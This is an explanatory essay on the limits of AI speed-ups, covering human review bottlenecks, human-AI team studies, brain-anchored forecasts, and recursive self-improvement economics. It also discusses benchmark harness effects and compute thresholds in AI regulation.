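Elon Musk has said that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, aims to build a high-bandwidth interface that would let people live in symbiosis with AI. He thinks fingers are too slow for communicating with computers. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through an implant, so a telephone would work just as well. They call the feeling of having far more to express than one can say "the Musk illusion". Their main evidence is that people think about one thing at a time. When two tasks compete, the second has to wait, and even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another.

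The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit. Angle, whose company Paradromics makes brain implants, accepts that behaviour is slow but argues that an implant must still record the brain in detail. He compares it to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the plate has only a few characters.

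Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious about the limit. All the measurements come from people using their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain, and how fast it might be is unknown. Jiang still expects diminishing returns from better interfaces, because they don't make people form their next intention any sooner.

If someone needs 20 minutes to work out what to say in a 600-word letter, typing it at 51 words per minute adds about 12 minutes, and dictating it at 160 adds about 4. A perfect neural link would cut the total from 32 minutes to 20, but dictation already cuts it to 24. A person who can neither speak nor type would gain far more. The 2023 speech implant reached 62 words per minute, faster than the average typist.

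A neural link could also give a machine information the user never decided to send. According to Jiang, electrodes can pick up signs of attention, fatigue, errors and words the user is preparing to say. A program might detect that its user has spotted a mistake even before the user reports it. But a word active in the brain may be one of several candidates, and the user may reject it. If the program has to be sure, it must ask the user to confirm, and the user's response speed then limits the exchange.

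More bandwidth into the brain would probably help even less. The six million colour-sensing cells in one eye can already transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, but a reader uses fewer than 50 bits per second.

### Whether the combination does better

People slow these systems down, and they don't reliably improve the results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. The combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64.

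A person working with a model can do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. Suppose a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right and a person gets 70. With the model's advice, the person corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes but overrules 12 of its right answers, so together they get 82 right. For the pair to beat the model, the person has to be able to tell when it is wrong.

This may explain why the outcome depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Combinations also lost performance in decision tasks, such as classifying an image, and did relatively better in tasks that involved creating something.

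Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI alone, by 0.35. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, perhaps because the person then has fewer chances to overrule a correct answer from the AI. However, the experiments were not designed to test the effect of dividing the task, and those that divided it may have differed in other ways.

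The 2026 result needs some caution because only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so the less favourable finding rests on a small part of the evidence. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The benchmark is also slightly harsh, because it uses the higher of two measured scores, which may be higher partly by chance. Even so, two largely separate sets of studies gave similar results, and there is little reason to think that adding a person to a stronger machine improves its answers by default.

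### Chess

Chess shows how a person's contribution can shrink as machines improve. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997. The next year Kasparov helped introduce "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to a better method of working with the machines.

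Chess programs of that time rarely missed a short tactical sequence, but they misjudged some long-term plans, and different programs made different mistakes. A skilled operator in such a team could help by comparing the programs and deciding which positions to search for longer.

Chess programs have become far stronger than any human player, and a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. The remaining test of whether a person can improve on a program is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and the international federation allows them to use programs. Nearly all games between its leading players end in draws. People still choose the openings and direct the search, but with so few decisive games it is hard to show that they do better than a program running alone.

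People are easy to remove from chess because the rules determine who won. In most work, a person has to decide what result is wanted and whether the machine has produced it.

### Review as the slow step

Amdahl's law also applies when a person is the serial part. If people have to do 20% of a job at their own pace, setting requirements and reviewing the result, the whole job can be at most five times faster, even if a machine does the rest instantly.

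Review constrains a company with many separate jobs less, because different people can review different changes at once, but each reviewer can still handle only a limited number. The instances in the Bun port wrote 690 million tokens. One person reading 250 words per minute would need more than 17 years of full-time work to read them all. Sumner could finish in 11 days only because he left most of the checking to compilers, tests and other instances.

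In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software firm using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a package of changes that a developer proposes to add to a program. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests.

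Output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month, a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same month. Their preferred estimate is an increase by a factor of 1.46. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new programs to work on, so they regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

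Review did not keep up:

| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |

These figures fit the serial-step argument quite well. The number of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer (volume multiplied by share) rose to about 1.7 times its original level, hardly more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. If the company had insisted on written comments for the original 39% of pull requests, the same reviewing effort would have supported only 1.7 times the original volume. The company reached 3.1 times by letting more changes through with a silent approval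 or no human review, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding coding agents that work with the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, projects increased by only 50% and releases by 30%. Quartz (2026) reports a 20% increase in releases and a 741% increase in lines of code.

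Amdahl's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose work other than coding originally took 64% of the time and stayed the same. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would then raise releases by 30%, and even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. The calculation treats more commits as faster coding, which could overstate the speedup, since developers may also be saving smaller or less useful changes.

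Demirer and colleagues express the same idea as an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which they estimate at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that AI and people had to work in fixed proportions, so extra AI would be useless without extra people. In economists' usual formula, Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. If people account for 20% of the effort, unlimited AI would raise output fivefold at 0.5 but only about 1.7 times at 0.25. An estimate from present tools may not hold at such extremes, but it suggests that the fivefold limit is optimistic for organisations as they now work.

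Weak demand may be part of the explanation, along with human bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use. If customers don't want more software, faster review won't help sell it.

### How fast the human share is shrinking

The 20% share of the work that people do can be reduced. If they do only 10%, the limit on speedup rises to ten times, and at 1% it rises to a hundred. Organisations can reduce the share by having people review only risky changes, having other programs review the rest, or writing tests that make most human review unnecessary.

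At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer nearly halved in little more than a year. That change alone would almost double the volume each reviewer could support. Within months of the target, AI programs were reviewing more pull requests than people were.

In open-source projects, human review of code has declined most where automation has gone furthest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents at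 once, the rate fell from around 50% to less than 30%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person with AI close without explicit review, and that contributors who don't own the code get such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members do. When people do review AI-written code, it can take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

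Less review removes the bottleneck only if the unreviewed work is good enough. At He and colleagues' company, developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But a change can stay in place for years and still contain a security hole or make the program harder to maintain, and these records would not show either problem.

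Tests and proofs are a safer way to reduce the human share of the work, because they replace a person's check with one that a machine can repeat on every change. Bun's extensive tests still missed some regressions. A new product has no old version to match, so people first have to decide what it should do, and the tests can only be as good as those decisions.

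## What the limits imply for estimates of AI capability

Any forecast of what AI will be able to do assumes that a particular limit matters for the work in question, and forecasters often apply one limit where another holds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, separated three ways in which a machine could surpass people:

- speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster
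- collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation
- quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking

Speed depends mainly on how quickly hardware can run one chain of dependent steps. A collective's capability depends on its total operations per second and on the links between its members. Hardware figures don't directly measure quality, which depends on what the operations achieve, though it helps if more information can reach each step.

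A single machine's specifications limit how fast a program runs on it, but not what an agent can do if it can rent a thousand more machines, call a solver or spend a week on a problem.

Adding up chips leads to the opposite mistake. The AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025, equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, could do 10²⁷ FLOP in less than two days at 40% utilisation. But training a single model of about 3 trillion parameters that quickly would require their sites to exchange around 6 terabytes of gradients roughly once a second, and most of the links needed for this don't exist.

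A thousand copies of a model can work on a thousand separate tasks at once, but they don't help with one long chain of reasoning. It is therefore a mistake to count them as one mind that thinks a thousand times faster or better.

### Forecasts anchored on the brain

The best-known forecast based on brain computation is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She asked how much computation it would take to train a model that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her lowest anchor was the computation one person's brain performs while growing up, which is 10²⁴ FLOP at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds (about 32 years). Her highest was the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She placed estimates for training a neural network that runs at roughly the brain's rate between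 these two.

Cotra weighted these anchors and combined them with forecasts of cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The anchors were so far apart that her median depended heavily on the weights. Even if training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, getting from the lowest anchor to the highest would take about 26 years.

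The largest known training run of 2024 used 50 times the computation in Cotra's lifetime anchor, and recent trends put the largest runs of late 2026 at about 1,000 times the anchor. These runs show that matching the brain's total computation isn't enough when the training method learns less from each operation. They don't refute Cotra's forecast, because she gave the lifetime anchor little weight. Her method also didn't separately account for what a model gains by reasoning longer at run time, which has since become an important source of ability.

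Later work relies more on measured ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

The brain is still a common yardstick for how much more efficient training could become. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, 100,000 times the human figure. They added another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because people spend little time on focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning algorithm. This gives a total range of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

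OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At the usual growth rate, the largest training runs by then would use closer to 10²⁷ FLOP, which would make the gap to the human lifetime three orders of magnitude instead of five and lower the middle of the range to 11. The estimate for a human lifetime is no more certain, since Carlsmith's mechanistic estimates of the brain would put it anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The additional 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are mostly a matter of judgement.

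### Counting copies

Another kind of estimate turns a cluster into a population. The 16,000 or so H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, for example, could afterwards run many instances of it:

1. At the economical setting in Erdil's calculation, eight H100s run 58 instances at 61 tokens per second each.
2. The cluster has 2,000 groups of eight, so it can run 116,000 instances.
3. A person talking at 160 words per minute produces about 3.5 tokens per second, so each instance writes about 17 times as fast as a person talks.
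4. Together, the instances produce as much text as two million people talking without a pause.

This assumes short contexts. An instance working on a long project might need 100,000 tokens of context, which take up about 50 gigabytes for a model of this size. The weights fill 405 of the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight H100s, which leaves room for only four such instances. The cluster's population then falls from 116,000 to 8,000. Eight Rubin GPUs have room for about 36, which gives 180,000 instances at NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site. These figures are rough because developers can compress the stored context, but they show that memory can reduce the population more than tenfold while the chips' FLOP/s stay the same.

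In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined a much more capable population, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would have millions of instances, each surpassing a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought clusters would be large enough to run them by about 2027.

His numbers are plausible. Seventeen times talking speed is within his range, and six sites like NVIDIA's could hold a million long-context instances of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, though a larger model would reduce the count. But the arithmetic covers only the speed and number of instances. The same arithmetic applies to Llama 3.1, which is not at genius level, so the quality of the instances is a separate assumption.

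It is also uncertain whether the instances of a model would work as a country. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that all instances of a model tend to have the same biases. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to overcome this eventually, because they can change a neural network much more freely than a brain.

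Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough exchange rate between quality and number. They treat the research labour of AI systems as:

- effective labour = number of instances × (capability)^*γ*

With capability measured by the exponential of Epoch's index, earlier estimates put *γ* at 0.15 to 0.3, which makes a gain of one index point equivalent to running 16 to 35% more instances. At that rate, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are equivalent to 11 to 120 times as many instances. But 120 copies of the older model probably could not do everything one copy of the newer one can. The rate may hold for small differences, but it must fail on tasks that the weaker model can't do at all. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the rate combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

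Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of the leading AI companies will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as they automate research. This headcount helps estimate costs, but 100,000 instances do a hundred times as much work as 1,000 only if the company has a hundred times as many separate, useful tasks for them.

Amodei expected his "country of geniuses" to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a speed-up of about ten. He did not simply multiply the number of instances by their speed either, because experiments take time and data are scarce.

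### AI research that speeds itself up

Extra AI researchers matter most in AI research, where they could produce better AI researchers. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the improvement can come from a distributed arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so it doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself.

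Cunningham and colleagues show why an explosion need not follow. They ask when progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and chips stayed the same. Their estimate has three parts:

1. Making algorithms about 15% more efficient raises a model's capability by one index point.
2. A model that is one point better raises the company's research effort by some percentage, *x*.
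3. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces about the same percentage increase in efficiency.

Progress therefore sustains itself if *x* is more than about 15%. If *x* is lower, each round of improvement contributes less than the last, and progress slows unless people add more researchers or chips.

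Cunningham and colleagues estimate *x* from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 index points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because AI tools had no clear benefit in early 2025, and get 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

Both numbers are uncertain. The threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they observe. But another survey of technical workers found that productivity rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, or 2 to 4% per point over the same 16 points. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that the return to research effort is 1.2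 to 1.9, where Cunningham and colleagues use 1. If the two measures are comparable, the threshold is between 8 and 13%. The paper concludes that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, two of Cunningham's team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

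#### Whether researchers can replace chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a larger number of them could run short of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between researchers and compute. If it is below 1, scarce compute eventually stops extra researchers from helping. In the usual formula, where *s* is the share of research spending that goes on compute and *σ* is the elasticity, unlimited researchers can speed up research by at most:

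- *s*^(−*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

The table gives this limit when half of the spending goes on compute.

| Elasticity | Largest speed-up from unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies to Epoch AI, which had argued that an acceleration driven by software could last only until compute ran short. Epoch AI acknowledged that there was no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research and pointed to manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. That figure comes from factories whose mix of workers and machines varied modestly, so it is weak evidence about what would happen with a million times as many researchers. The same formula also implies that unlimited chips would make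 today's researchers only five times as fast, which is open to doubt.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at AI companies. In their main model, the two replace each other easily. In an alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to zero. The results differ because the models count compute differently. If a company gets ten times as many chips but each important experiment also becomes ten times as large, it can run no more of those experiments than before.

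So the dispute depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Some evidence suggests that they often can't. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If progress depends on scale, more researchers can't replace larger training runs. But the data are limited, and AI researchers might find ways to learn more from small runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) can't resolve the dispute, because its model covers only how AI replaces human thinking and leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute.

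#### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Even a company with plenty of chips would need time to improve its AI models. Trammell gives the example of a factory whose owners want to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they have to find, install and test improvements, then use the results to plan the next round. The company couldn't avoid this process by trying every possible model at once, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit weights has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, far more than anyone could store.

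He argues that standard growth models overlook this. They allow for diminishing returns but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide and combine their work, such as tools for coordinating teams of agents. If this technology improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves too slowly, automation makes growth faster but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

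AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new instances can start with the same knowledge and read the same experiment logs. Trammell expects this to allow one large jump in how many can work together, followed by a new limit, which nobody has measured. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

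Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training has two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls by slightly less than half, and further work on the same process can save almost no more. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may improve fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a given program run faster, while the abilities most useful to the rest of the economy improve more slowly. Revenue from better models could relieve some of these shortages by paying for chips, but building data centres takes longer than changing software.

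### Faster thought and the physical world

Outside AI research, a fast machine has to wait for information to arrive. Sandberg observes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that the world looks dim and noisy to a fast sensor. If a camera pixel receives 10,000 photons per second, it gets about 100 per picture at 100 pictures per second. At a million pictures per second, it gets none in most pictures. A faster processor can't recover information that hasn't reached the camera.

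Acting on the physical world is slow too. If a robot arm takes half a second to move, a processor with one-nanosecond steps completes 500 million of them before the movement ends. Small, fast devices reduce the wait, but they have to be close to whatever they act on. Testing can also require waiting. If a fault in a program appears about once a month in normal use, one tester will take about a month to see it, however quickly the programmer thinks, though thirty testers might find it in a day.

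Speed is most valuable when it gets a decision in before a deadline. An airbag's control unit has to decide within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash. Dedicated electronics could already do this in the early 1970s, and Sandberg says faster computing has since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. A machine can also decide too early. Oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted a message recalling the Yom Kippur War of 1973, because checking the news takes too long in a market that rewards speed.

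Speed superintelligence would have its largest advantage in mathematics and programming, where a machine can run its own tests, and a smaller one in work that depends on growing cells, building factories or persuading committees.

### What a benchmark score includes

Measured scores avoid some of these problems, but they reflect the whole system, not only the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

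| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The model was the same in every row. It did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, and it cost less. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. More computation doesn't explain the improvement. The adapter let the model use what it had already worked out, so more information could reach each new step.

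The two scores are valid for different purposes. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same conditions. The adapter shows what a customer can get from OpenAI's own system. It may also be closer to the conditions for the people ARC Prize tested, who remembered their reasoning between moves. In another setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, and it built its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

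Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the lower score came from the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher when it kept its reasoning and compressed its context. With the standard harness for both, GPT-6 Astra still leads by a wide margin, 62.7% to 7.8%.

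The budget is also part of the system being tested. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models the same 68 open problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five of the problems, three more than in the benchmark run. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so it took eleven times the money to get two and a half times as many solutions. Every solution to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, above the $300 limit.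 The limit therefore lowered the score, but money was not the only obstacle, because 172 attempts on other problems all failed.

The required format also matters, because a model could find a proof and still run out of money writing it in Lean. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof used. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists the other parts of the system: sub-agents, a persistent memory, mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers.

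By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 3% score in September came from a fair comparison of five models under one set of conditions, but it was a poor guide to what AI could do with a different model and budget.

### Thresholds on training computation

Some laws use total training computation to decide which models need more oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On recent trends, the largest training runs of late 2026 use about ten times SB 53's threshold, so both laws cover the leading developers.

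A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is the same size whether it takes place in one building or twenty, but splitting it across sites makes a rule about data centre size easier to avoid. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters with more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s in a single data centre. That is about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic. Two sites with 60,000 H100s each would have stayed below the threshold, although NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia suggests that they could train one model almost as fast as a single site.

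Regulators also have to detect distributed runs. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, say that worries about detection are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, and governments could track their chip purchases. Cloud companies know which customers rent large numbers of chips, and laying fibre between sites is hard to hide. Distributed reinforcement learning would be harder to detect, because the sites exchange much less data and may not need special fibre.

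Training runs over the internet are not yet large enough to test these rules. Training Covenant-72B this way took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, one-twentieth of the European threshold.

The capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to also rises over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can achieve with 10²⁵ FLOP what took 10²⁶ about two years earlier. A threshold that once covered only the most capable models then covers many ordinary ones, and some models below it are as capable as those that first caused concern.

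Training totals exclude computation at run time. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, ten times as much training computation adds about 15 index points, roughly the same gain as running 9 to 90 times as many instances. A developer could therefore keep training computation at a tenth of a threshold and make up the difference by running that many more instances. This works only for tasks where extra attempts or longer reasoning help, but those include some that worry regulators, such as searching software for security holes.

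Users can make the same trade without the developer. GPT-6 Astra's training total was the same whether Epoch AI spent $300 or $1,384 on a problem, and whichever of the two harnesses it used. Regulators can use the training total to decide which developers to examine, but to find out what a model can do, they have to test it with the tools, memory and budget that its users could give it.
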